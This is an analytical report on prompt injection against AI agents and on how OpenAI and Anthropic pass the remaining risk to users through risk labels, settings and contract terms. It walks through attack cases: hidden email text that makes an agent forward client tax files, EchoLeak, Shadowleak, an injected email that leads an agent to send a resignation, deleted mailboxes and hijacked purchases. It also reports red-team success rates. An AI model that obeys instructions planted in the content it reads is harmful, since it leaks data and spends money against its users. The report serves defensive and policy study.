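# Who bears the risk of prompt injection: how AI vendors pass it to developers and users

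## What remains after the defences, and the ways a vendor can pass it on

Prompt injection is an attack that makes an AI system follow instructions in text it was only meant to process. It affects software built on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The term dates from 2022. The problem has become more serious since companies began to sell agents, which are AI systems that act for someone by browsing, sending messages, running code or buying things. An attacker who hijacks an agent can make it send a file or pay a bill, as well as give a bad answer.

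Companies that sell agents concede that they cannot eliminate the risk of prompt injection. Through warnings, settings and contract terms, they usually pass the remaining risk to the business or person using the agent. This arrangement can be defended on the grounds that users choose what to connect an agent to and that hardly any software supplier promises perfection. Its obvious weakness is that users often cannot see the attack.

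### How the attack works

Suppose an employee of a small accountancy firm asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The agent has access to the mailbox and the firm's shared folders. One message looks like a routine query about an invoice, but it also contains white text on a white background telling the agent to find the latest client tax files and forward them to a certain address. The employee cannot see this text, but the agent processes it with the rest of the message. If the attack works, the agent sends the files and then summarises the inbox as requested, without the employee having clicked on anything or asked for anything more than a summary.

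Security engineers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system will later process. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack similar to the example, called EchoLeak, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack began with a single email and required only that the victim use Copilot as usual. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

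Criminals now send such messages too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The email paired a conventional lure, a password-protected attachment, with hidden text that could make an AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

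Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, a problem engineers have solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. Engineers prevent this by sending the database its command and the visitor's input separately, so that it never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained that a model predicts what follows a run of text, with no distinction inside it between "data" and "instruction". He concluded on 8 December 2025 that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. OpenAI has conceded much the same, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers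 like ChatGPT Atlas*.

A vendor can train a model to give its real instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or run a filter that looks for attacks. Each of these defences can lower the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a given test that make the system do what the attacker wants. But they add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks, and an attacker can keep rewording a blocked message. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall to fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public contest among human attackers. However, when the team, at Google DeepMind, set a group of AI agents to search for new attacks, all seven models tested failed in some scenarios, and the most robust failed in about a third.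 The team had switched off Google's outer layers of defence and used mostly harmless goals, so the figure measures the model alone and does not forecast losses.

### What is left, and who can end up with it

Residual risk is the chance of a successful attack that remains after the vendor's defences are in place. Even a very small chance per attack can add up. If an agent meets 1,000 hostile emails in a year, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real attacks are not independent, since attackers reuse what succeeds, so this is only an illustration. Attackers hijacked every model in the public contest, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) also point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that a low success rate still matters when an agent may process thousands of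 outside inputs a day.

The harm a successful prompt injection can do depends on what the agent can access. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool connected to the model. He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

Few prompt injection incidents have been recorded. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. Yet it would not make the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' heavy spending on defence, which it says means few clean cases reach a public database.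 That is plausible but hard to check, because the count would also be low if criminals had easier methods. For now, the argument over who should pay is mostly about losses that have not yet happened.

Several parties could bear such a loss. In the accountancy example, the employee is the user, the person who gives the agent its task. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work on its own systems or in front of its customers. The firm may have bought the agent from a small software company, the developer, which builds a product or workflow on someone else's model. The vendor, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, supplies the model or the agent. These roles can merge. For example, a person who runs OpenAI's own browser agent at home deals with the vendor with no developer or deployer in between.

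Some of the risk also falls on third parties who never chose to use an agent. The clearest case is the firm's clients, whose files are stolen. Banks can also be exposed. Mascellino describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI summariser to add a fake priority task changing a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. The bank receives that order from a genuine customer, carries it out, and may later face a demand for the money back.

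The attacker is in principle liable for the whole loss but rarely pays, because the victim first has to find out who the attacker was. The email that Barracuda examined came from a public-sector domain and showed the same mailbox as sender and recipient. The victim's own records may not help much either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a scenario in which an intruder takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's privileges to approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every step.

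Sometimes the victim has no log of the attack. Shadowleak, which researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's research agent when it was connected to Gmail, sent data out from the vendor's service, so the user's browser and company network might have no record of it. Even if the attacker is known, they may live abroad or have spent the money. The loss then stays with whoever first suffered it, unless a contract or a law shifts it to someone else.

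### Six means of passing the risk on

A vendor has six main ways to leave residual risk with its customers.

- Disclosure. The vendor publishes the risk in a label, a help page or a blog post, often with advice on safe use. A customer who goes ahead does so with notice.
- Opt-in settings. The vendor ships a risky feature switched off, or offers a safer mode beside it, such as the "logged out mode" in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which works without the user's passwords. The customer who picks the riskier setting has made a choice that the vendor can point to later.
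- Approval prompts. The agent asks the user to confirm an action, such as a payment, before taking it. If the action turns out to be the attacker's, the user has said yes to it.
- Responsibility clauses. Under the terms of service, the customer is responsible for checking what the system produces, and sometimes for what the agent does.
- Disclaimers with liability caps. The vendor refuses promises about quality and limits what it will pay if a claim succeeds anyway.
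- Refusing to treat a report as a vulnerability. A researcher reports an attack, and the vendor replies that the product is working as intended or that the user accepted the risk. No fix follows, and whoever runs the product has to cope.

Microsoft did the opposite with EchoLeak. It listed the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and repaired its own service, so customers did not have to defend themselves against it.

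Most of these methods also have a sound use. A warning lets a cautious buyer stay away, and a setting that is off by default protects everyone who never turns it on. Barracuda, which has no model of its own to defend, recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier details. These measures become a problem when a vendor relies on them for more protection than they give, for instance by treating a click on "allow" as proof that the user understood what would happen.

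### The contract terms in plain words

In written agreements, vendors pass on most of the risk through four legal terms. Suppose the accountancy firm pays $600 a year for its agent, and the leaked tax files cost it $80,000 in legal advice, notices to clients and lost business.

A warranty is a promise about a product's quality that gives the customer a claim if the vendor breaks it. If the vendor had promised that the agent would never send files without permission, the firm could seek its $80,000. A disclaimer is a contract term that excludes a promise or liability the vendor might otherwise owe. The usual short form is "as is", meaning the customer takes the product with whatever faults it has.

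A liability cap sets the most a supplier will pay, often the fees for a set period. If the firm won on a ground the disclaimer didn't cover, a cap of one year's fees would limit its recovery to $600, and it would bear the other $79,400 itself. AI companies' terms usually combine an "as is" clause, a disclaimer of warranties and a cap, according to The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026).

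An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims of a stated kind. If the vendor indemnifies the firm, the vendor pays when a client sues the firm. If the firm indemnifies the vendor and the client sues the vendor, the firm may have to cover that claim on top of its own losses. The security newsletter Secure Agentics reports that Anthropic's commercial customers indemnify Anthropic against claims that arise from their use of the model's outputs. Its writer also recalls a chief executive who assumed that the company could claim against the model provider if an agent went wrong, though under terms like these it mostly could not.

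The vendor's terms don't bind the firm's clients, who never agreed to them and can still seek compensation from the business they dealt with. In a Canadian case about a chatbot's wrong advice, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity; the tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. That case involved no attacker, but it shows how a deployer can be liable to an injured customer. If the vendor's contract sets a low cap on liability, the deployer owes the customer the full amount and can recover very little of it from the vendor.

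### Taking care and paying

The party that must take precautions against an attack may not be the party that pays when they fail, though most discussions of this subject treat the two responsibilities as one. A law could require the accountancy firm to keep its agent out of the client folders and still make the vendor pay for a leak that happened anyway. It could also require strong defences from the vendor and leave any remaining loss with the firm.

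Official guidance covers precautions in much more detail than payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies address secure design mainly to developers, testing and training to developers and vendors, and deployment and monitoring to vendors and "operators", meaning organisations that run agents. They advise organisations to give agents as few privileges as possible and use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The NCSC's advice of August 2026 called for isolated environments, human oversight and tight access controls, as Mascellino reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The six agencies also tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. An internal policy can name the manager who owns the risk, but it cannot make a vendor share the cost. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When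 an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the question of who is liable when an agent harms a consumer as wide open.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 German case about false statements in Google's AI search summaries. Google argued that users can check the answers themselves and generally know better than to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and held Google liable, because the summaries were an expression of the company's own business. Users may well have been able to check the answers, but that did not mean they had to bear the loss.

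The case for leaving the loss with users is even weaker on this point for prompt injection, because users can look up a doubtful answer but can't check text they don't see, such as white text on a white background. In the accountancy example, the vendor can retrain the model and the firm can restrict the folders, but the employee can do little except decline to use the agent. The UK's data protection regulator acknowledged part of this problem in a January 2026 report on agents, quoted by Secure Agentics. It wrote that making end users responsible for governance is unlikely to work in every case, and suggested that suppliers may eventually have to build in robust controls before deployment. That would make suppliers responsible for the precautions, but would not by itself determine who pays the $80,000.

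## OpenAI: from a risk label to terms that make the user responsible

OpenAI itself does much of the work of preventing prompt injection, but its contract makes the customer bear nearly all the losses from a successful attack. It reached that position in stages, from a security post in December 2025 to a contract revised in November 2026. Only the contract binds customers, but the earlier documents show what OpenAI knew about the risk when it wrote the terms.

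### The Atlas post

In the agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser, ChatGPT views pages, clicks and types as the user would, often on sites where the user is already logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) announced a security update on 22 December, after the company found a new class of attacks in its own testing.

To find such attacks, OpenAI built an automated attacker, a language model rewarded in training for successful attacks. The attacker drafts a hostile email or page and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full trace of what the target agent would do, including reasoning that OpenAI does not show to outsiders. The attacker then revises its draft, repeating the process several times. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came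 across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent against the best automated attacks and gave the new model to all Atlas users. The updated agent notices the planted email and asks the user how to proceed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

No customer could do this work, because only OpenAI has the reasoning traces and can retrain the model. Even so, OpenAI conceded in the post that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which trick people into giving up money or access. It ended the post by advising users to stay logged out where the task allows, check confirmation requests carefully, and give narrow instructions instead of telling an agent to deal with their email however it sees fit.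 OpenAI added that narrow instructions make attacks harder but do not eliminate the risk.

The advice is sensible, but most of it would not have helped in OpenAI's own demonstration. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, which is already a narrow instruction, and had to be logged in because the task involved their own mailbox. Only a confirmation request could have stopped the resignation, if the agent had made one and the user had read it.

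### A label with a legal consequence

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI began putting a standard "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding assistant, Codex. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a developer who wants Codex to look up documentation online. The developer has to turn on network access, and the settings screen shows the label, explains what changes and when such access is appropriate, and lets the developer limit Codex to a list of approved sites. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it determines that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable for general use.

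The launch post presented the label as information for users, but OpenAI's help page, *Elevated Risk labels*, also attaches a legal consequence to it. OpenAI offers labelled features on an "optional and early access basis", and its standard representations (statements of fact that the other party relies on when entering a contract) and warranties for generally available services don't apply to them. On the same page, OpenAI identifies prompt injection as the most common risk of these features and tells users to turn them on only if they understand and are comfortable with the additional risks.

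The carve-out changes little for someone with a personal account, because OpenAI gives consumers no warranties anyway. It matters more to a business whose agreement contains promises about the service. OpenAI decides which features carry the label and for how long, so it can exclude a risky feature from those promises by labelling it. It has some reason to use the label sparingly, since a warning puts off cautious buyers.

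The bigger weakness is the condition that users understand the risk. The help page doesn't say how often attacks succeed, even though OpenAI has an automated attacker that could help produce a figure. Customers can learn from the label that the risk exists, but not whether an attack's chance of success is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million.

### The Service Terms

OpenAI's *Service terms*, last updated on 13 November 2026, set the rules for particular features. They supplement the main agreement (the Terms of Use for a personal account, or a separate contract for a business) and override it where the two conflict. Customers accept both by using the product. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, an OpenAI guidance page from July 2025, states that every user of the company's earlier agent has agreed to the terms.

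Section 2 covers any feature OpenAI offers as an alpha, preview, early access or beta version. The customer takes these features "as-is", without warranties or any indemnity. OpenAI specifically declines to promise that the customer's content "will be secure or not lost or damaged". Because the help page describes labelled features as "early access", OpenAI can argue that section 2 applies to all of them, even those on sale for months. A customer could reply that a note on a help page doesn't make a finished product a beta.

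Section 7 deals with apps, the connections through which ChatGPT exchanges information with outside services and acts on them, for instance to request a table at a restaurant. Users are "solely responsible" for the actions they take through apps, and use them "at your own risk". OpenAI tells them in capital letters not to enable an app unless they know and trust the service behind it and have read its terms. It also disclaims responsibility for data once an app has passed it to a service that OpenAI doesn't own. (The makers of apps accept separate terms, which belong to a later section.)

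This is good advice against a malicious app, but it does almost nothing against prompt injection through a trustworthy one. A trustworthy email service can still deliver a message from a stranger, as in the resignation demonstration. Checking who runs the service doesn't tell the user who will send them messages.

Section 14, on agents, is the most recent of the three. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched "dots" on 29 September 2026. Dots are always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, logged the new section the next day (*Change record*, 2026). That is the capture date, so OpenAI may have published the text slightly earlier. But ConductAtlas had logged the previous change to the document on 22 September, so OpenAI most likely added the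 section when it launched dots.

The section applies to dots and "related agentic features", a phrase it does not define, and has three parts.

- Responsibility. The user decides what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and is responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares "on your behalf".
- Oversight. The user must supervise the agent as closely as the task and its possible consequences require. This includes setting clear instructions and limits, and reviewing what the agent does and sends.
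- Purchases and payments. The user is responsible for transactions made on their behalf. They must give the agent suitable guidance, monitor their accounts, and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

None of the three parts mentions prompt injection or covers an agent that an outsider has hijacked, although OpenAI had been writing publicly about that possibility for most of a year.

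The oversight duty also fits poorly with what OpenAI is selling. It presents dots as assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and save the user time, but a user who reviewed every action and message would lose much of that time. OpenAI does some of the supervision itself. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts and custom rules that the user can set. If the check fails, however, section 14 still makes the user responsible for the action. On 2 December 2026 the company extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and enabled them by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. According to the start of section 14, the customer decides how to use dots, but an Enterprise customer who does not want them has to turn them off.

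### The most that OpenAI would pay

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) govern personal accounts everywhere except the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where users have a different agreement. OpenAI provides its services "as is" and disclaims all warranties, including any promise that content will be secure. It excludes indirect and consequential losses, such as lost profits or data, and caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. All these limits apply only as far as the law allows. The legal restrictions are covered in the later sections on European, British and American law.

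OpenAI's *Business Terms* cover its API (the interface through which developers build on its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and other services for companies. OpenAI has capped each side's liability to the other at the total the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities. A business that could prove gross negligence might recover more than its fees. The consumer terms have no such exception, only a general one for cases where the law forbids the limit.

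A sole trader who uses a personal account for work also risks having to indemnify OpenAI, because the Terms of Use require businesses and organisations to cover third-party claims arising from their use of the service. Those could include a claim by a client whose card the agent misused.

### A $900 purchase

Suppose a customer in the United States asks an agent to buy a replacement laptop battery for about $60. An attacker has hidden text on one of the product pages to tell the agent that the battery is unsafe and that the correct replacement is a $900 laptop from a shop the attacker controls. The agent orders the laptop, and the shop sends nothing.

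How the customer pays makes a large difference. One option is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 for Pro subscribers in the United States. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the customer reviews the items, total and card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one. A customer who expected to pay $60 would probably notice a total of $900 and refuse. If they approved it without looking, OpenAI would have a record of what they had authorised.

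The customer might instead have let the agent use a shop account with a stored card. Atlas is designed to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase, but a successful attack might bypass this step. OpenAI also expects users to eventually leave purchases entirely to the agent, within limits on spending, category or time period, but a $1,000 spending limit would not stop this order.

If the order went through on the stored card without the customer's approval, OpenAI would start with section 14, which makes the customer responsible for transactions made on their behalf. It could argue that the customer had given the agent the account, the card and the power to buy. The customer could answer that the agent made the purchase on the attacker's behalf. The Atlas post supports that answer, because in it OpenAI described prompt injection as hijacking an agent into following "an attacker's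 intent, rather than the user's". The contract does not specify whether such a purchase counts as made on the customer's behalf.

OpenAI could also argue that the customer failed to supervise the agent, but it is hard to say how much oversight is "appropriate" for the purchase of a $60 battery. Few people would watch an agent throughout such a small errand, and the customer had given the kind of narrow instruction that OpenAI recommends. However, the possible consequences depended on the card's spending limit, and section 14 tells users to take consequences into account.

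If the agent had ordered through the shop's own ChatGPT app, section 7 would also apply. It makes users solely responsible for "the actions you take using Apps", though the customer could argue that they did not take this action. Section 2 would add little for a consumer, even if the feature carried an Elevated Risk label, because the Terms of Use already disclaim every warranty. OpenAI's indemnity for business customers would not help an employer in the same position either, because the version in the Service Terms covers claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property.

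In practice, the customer would first ask the card issuer for a refund, as section 14 directs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) also says that purchases keep the card's existing protections for "eligible disputes". Whether an issuer must refund a purchase made by a hijacked agent depends on payment law, which is covered in its own section below. If the issuer does refund it, the customer gets the $900 back, OpenAI pays nothing, and the issuer bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the shop.

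If the issuer refuses, the customer would need legal grounds for a claim against OpenAI, such as carelessness in letting the agent skip a confirmation. OpenAI could reply that the $900 was an indirect or consequential loss, which its terms exclude altogether. If the loss counts as direct, the cap applies. With illustrative subscription prices, the cap works out as follows.

| What the customer paid in the past 12 months | Most OpenAI would owe | Least the customer would bear of the $900 |
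|---|---|---|
| Nothing (free account) | $100 | $800 |
| $60 ($20 a month for three months) | $100 | $800 |
| $240 ($20 a month for a year) | $240 | $660 |
| $2,400 ($200 a month for a year) | $2,400 | $0 |

A customer would have to pay $75 a month for a year before the cap covered the whole purchase. The cap depends on the subscription fee, not on what the agent could spend, so giving an agent a card with a higher limit increases only the customer's exposure.

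A court would need to settle whether a hijacked purchase is made "on your behalf", how much oversight is appropriate, whether the loss is direct, and whether the disclaimers and cap are enforceable. Under the Terms of Use, few such disputes are likely to reach one. Customers must first try to resolve the matter informally, for up to 60 days, and then go to private arbitration. They can take an individual claim to small claims court instead, or opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account. The terms prohibit class actions, although an arbitrator may hear similar claims in batches when 25 or more customers with the same or similar lawyers file them. An arbitrator's award or a small claims judgment would resolve one customer's $900 dispute without making the wording any clearer for other customers.

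### Lockdown Mode

Alongside the labels, OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode, an optional setting to stop attackers from using prompt injection to steal data. It uses fixed rules to disable or restrict certain features, so unlike most defences, it doesn't depend on a model or filter recognising an attack. For example, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request carries the user's data outside OpenAI's network.

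In its update of 4 June 2026, OpenAI said that the mode limits or turns off live web access, images in responses, Deep Research (including shopping research), Agent Mode, network access in Canvas, live connections to other services and file downloads. These restrictions make it harder for a hijacked model to send anything out, but they don't prevent prompt injection. A stored page can contain the same hidden text as the live one, and the model may still follow it, for instance by giving the user a false summary.

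At first OpenAI offered the mode only on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. It intended the mode for a small group of people, such as executives and security teams, and said most users did not need it. In June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. Personal users can turn it on in their security settings, though availability still depends on the account and the progress of the rollout, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. Administrators of managed workspaces can allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, for people using the mode.

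So the user has to know that the setting exists, judge whether they are a likely target, and give up many of the features that make an agent useful. The setting would have protected the customer in the battery example mainly by making Agent Mode unavailable. OpenAI has a fair reason for leaving the setting off by default, since 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and most would lose useful features to avoid an attack that few have yet suffered. But a customer who leaves it off bears the risk of an attack, and may be paying for features they can't use if they turn it on.

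If a customer leaves Lockdown Mode off, OpenAI could later cite that as evidence that the customer's oversight was inadequate. For intellectual property claims, the Service Terms already remove a business customer's indemnity if it disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant safety feature. Section 14 has no equivalent rule about Lockdown Mode.

### The comparison with scams

The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. People can learn to resist scams, which exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust. Prompt injection exploits a weakness in language models, so OpenAI has to find a technical fix. The Decoder argued that by equating the two, the company shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because humans do too.

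This is right about who can act, but the comparison describes the attacks better than The Decoder allows. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple commands to override the agent's instructions. If that is so, there may be no single flaw to repair, and OpenAI is right to expect a long contest with attackers. This supports its prediction about the technology, but it doesn't explain why the user should bear the loss, because the attacker deceives OpenAI's agent and the user never gets a chance to be suspicious.

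OpenAI could defend section 14 by comparing the user to an employer, since employers often have to bear the loss when a swindler fools their staff. OpenAI also says it wants people to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. But an employer chooses and trains its staff and can check their past performance. A ChatGPT user can set instructions and permissions, while OpenAI controls the training and holds most of the evidence about performance. Even when people are scammed, it doesn't follow that they should bear the loss, since some countries now require banks to refund many victims.

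OpenAI has a stronger argument, which is that some users may be comfortable with the risks of network access and people should be able to decide for themselves, especially when working with private data. A developer running Codex on a test project with no secrets in it can sensibly accept a risk that a hospital would refuse, and OpenAI can't always tell the two apart. The argument works well for the developer, who understands the setting, can restrict the approved sites and would bear most of the loss. It is weaker for someone at home who connects a dot to the family's email, because they are less able to judge the risk and some of the private information belongs to relatives and friends who had no say in the decision.

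OpenAI can also say that it helps to protect users. Besides training its models and scanning for attacks, it checks links and confines what the agent runs to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Because it runs a central service, it can learn from an attack on one customer and protect the rest. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", welcomed this rapid response when OpenAI described it for Atlas, since it should give each new attack only a short time to work. He noted that it was still bad news for users caught by a previously unseen attack. OpenAI learns from attacks on those users how to protect everyone else, which is a reason to spread their losses across all its customers through the subscription price, but its present terms leave most of the losses with the users attacked first.

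## Anthropic and Google: browser agents that publish the risk and assign it to the user

Anthropic publishes how often attacks on its browser agent succeed in testing, a figure that OpenAI leaves out of its risk labels. The rate was 11.2% in August 2025 and is now below 0.1%, though the two figures come from different tests. Google has described its browser agent's defences in detail without giving a rate. Both companies say that users are responsible for what the agent does, including the purchases it makes.

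Claude in Chrome is a Chrome extension for Anthropic's paying customers, and auto browse is a feature of Gemini in Chrome, the assistant Google builds into the browser. Like OpenAI's Atlas, both agents can use the user's logged-in accounts, so an instruction hidden on one website may lead the agent to take data from another.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic started with a pilot for 1,000 subscribers. Its *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports a test of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in which 23.6% of attacks succeeded without safety measures and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for the mailbox to be cleared out for "mailbox hygiene", and the agent deleted the user's emails without checking first. The new measures stopped that attack and cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a small set of browser-specific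 attacks, such as those using form fields that people can't see. Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental autonomous mode, so the rates don't describe users who kept the default setting and approved risky actions themselves.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported results from an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic counted successes as a share of the attacks the model encountered. Against the new Opus 4.5 model, 7.6% of attacks succeeded with the pilot's safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate was a "meaningful risk", but it was confident enough to open the extension to every subscriber on its Max plan.

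Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, gives an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the test only as internal testing that combines known effective techniques, which closely matches its description of the November attacker. By the time it released Opus 4.8, however, Anthropic had a harder test, for which professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses) had helped it find new attacks in 129 more complex environments. With safeguards on, 0.5% of attempts succeeded when the model reasoned before acting, and none succeeded when it did not reason first. With reasoning, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 3.9% of the environments. The help page therefore seems to quote a result from the older, easier test.

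Anthropic made the extension available on all paid plans in 2026. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the company retired its original test because none of its attacks succeeded against three newer models, even without the outer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results from 110 browser environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. With the strongest safeguards, none did.

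| Test | Model | Success rate without safeguards | Success rate with newest safeguards at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025: adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Help page: known effective techniques combined | Opus 4.8 | Not given | Below 0.08% |
| Opus 4.8 system card: 129 environments, ten attempts each | Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 31.5% | 0.5% |
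| September 2026: 110 environments, ten attempts each | Fable 5.1, with reasoning | 2.6% | 0% |

### Why the figures don't form a single series

The agents have clearly improved, but the tests also changed, so the figures in the last column are not directly comparable. Opus 4.5's rate was 1.4% in November 2025, but when Anthropic later ran the same model with the strongest safeguards of that month against the red-teamers' attacks, 16.7% succeeded. Some test settings may also have differed, but most of the gap probably reflects better attacks. A customer who relied on the 1.4% figure could not have known that skilled attackers could succeed about 12 times as often.

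Repeated attempts also raise an attack's success rate. VentureBeat reported that in one set of tests, where Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%. Users therefore need to know how many attempts a reported success rate covers.

Results for one type of work don't carry over to another. Fable 5.1 had a perfect score in the browser test, but a stronger automated attacker succeeded in 12.8% of attempts on coding tasks, even with filters scanning for injected instructions. It succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions because the attacker trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually can't practise on their target's exact setup, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

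No attacks succeeded in the browser test, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. The ten attempts in each environment are likely to succeed or fail together, so the test is closer to 110 independent trials than to 1,100, and 2.7% is the upper bound at 95% confidence for no successes in 110 trials. That bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, which the red-teamers had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns in the system card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

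### From a success rate to a yearly loss

An attack success rate applies only once an attack has reached the agent. To estimate a yearly loss, a user would also need to know how many attacks the agent will meet and what each success would cost:

expected yearly loss = attacks met in a year × success rate × average loss per successful attack

Suppose attacks succeed at the help page's upper rate of 0.08% and each success costs the user $900, the price of the laptop in the previous section. A user whose agent meets one attack a year then has an expected loss of 72 cents. With 100 attacks, the expected loss is $72. If those 100 attacks are as good as the red-teamers' and succeed 0.5% of the time, it rises to $450. All three results are compatible with what Anthropic has published about the same model.

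Hardly any users know which case applies to them. An agent that works only on a company's own dashboard may never encounter an attack, while one that sorts email from strangers could encounter many. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so attacks also tend to arrive together. A user's risk might therefore be close to zero for months and then very high on the day a new attack starts to circulate.

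Anthropic can better estimate how often attacks occur. Some of the attacks in its training library come from real-world monitoring, so it sees at least some of what its customers' agents encounter. Its help page gives users the attack success rate but not how often attacks occur.

### Anthropic's responsibility clause

Near the end of the help page, under the heading "Your responsibility", Anthropic tells users: "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf." The list that follows covers messages, published content, purchases, financial transactions, and any data the agent accesses or changes, with no exception for a hijacked agent. As with OpenAI's terms, a user could argue that an agent following an attacker's instructions is not acting on the user's behalf.

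Anthropic's rules for the agent support that argument. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that Claude is prohibited from taking whatever the user's settings. They include purchases, permanent deletions and "completing instructions from emails or web content", which is a fair description of prompt injection. If an attack makes Claude buy something, the agent has broken two of these prohibitions, but under the help page the user is still responsible for the purchase. It is hard to see how users could have authorised something that Anthropic told them the agent was not allowed to do. Anthropic could reply that a prohibition describes the agent's design and does not guarantee the result, since it also warns users that the risk is not zero.

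Anthropic also strongly advises users not to let the agent manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or medical information, or use work accounts that hold sensitive company data. It gives the same advice about sites containing other people's personal information, which would rule out almost any email inbox. Yet when Anthropic announced the general release, it promoted using the extension on internal dashboards and vendor portals through the customer's existing logins. Its example of the danger of prompt injection was a user asking Claude to draft email replies. Customers who use the product as advertised may therefore be ignoring the safety advice, and Anthropic could use that against them after a loss.

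For customers who have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, the browser extension is off by default. An administrator can enable it, but Anthropic's agreement on handling health data still does not cover it. A hospital that needs the agreement's protection has to keep patient records out of the agent's reach.

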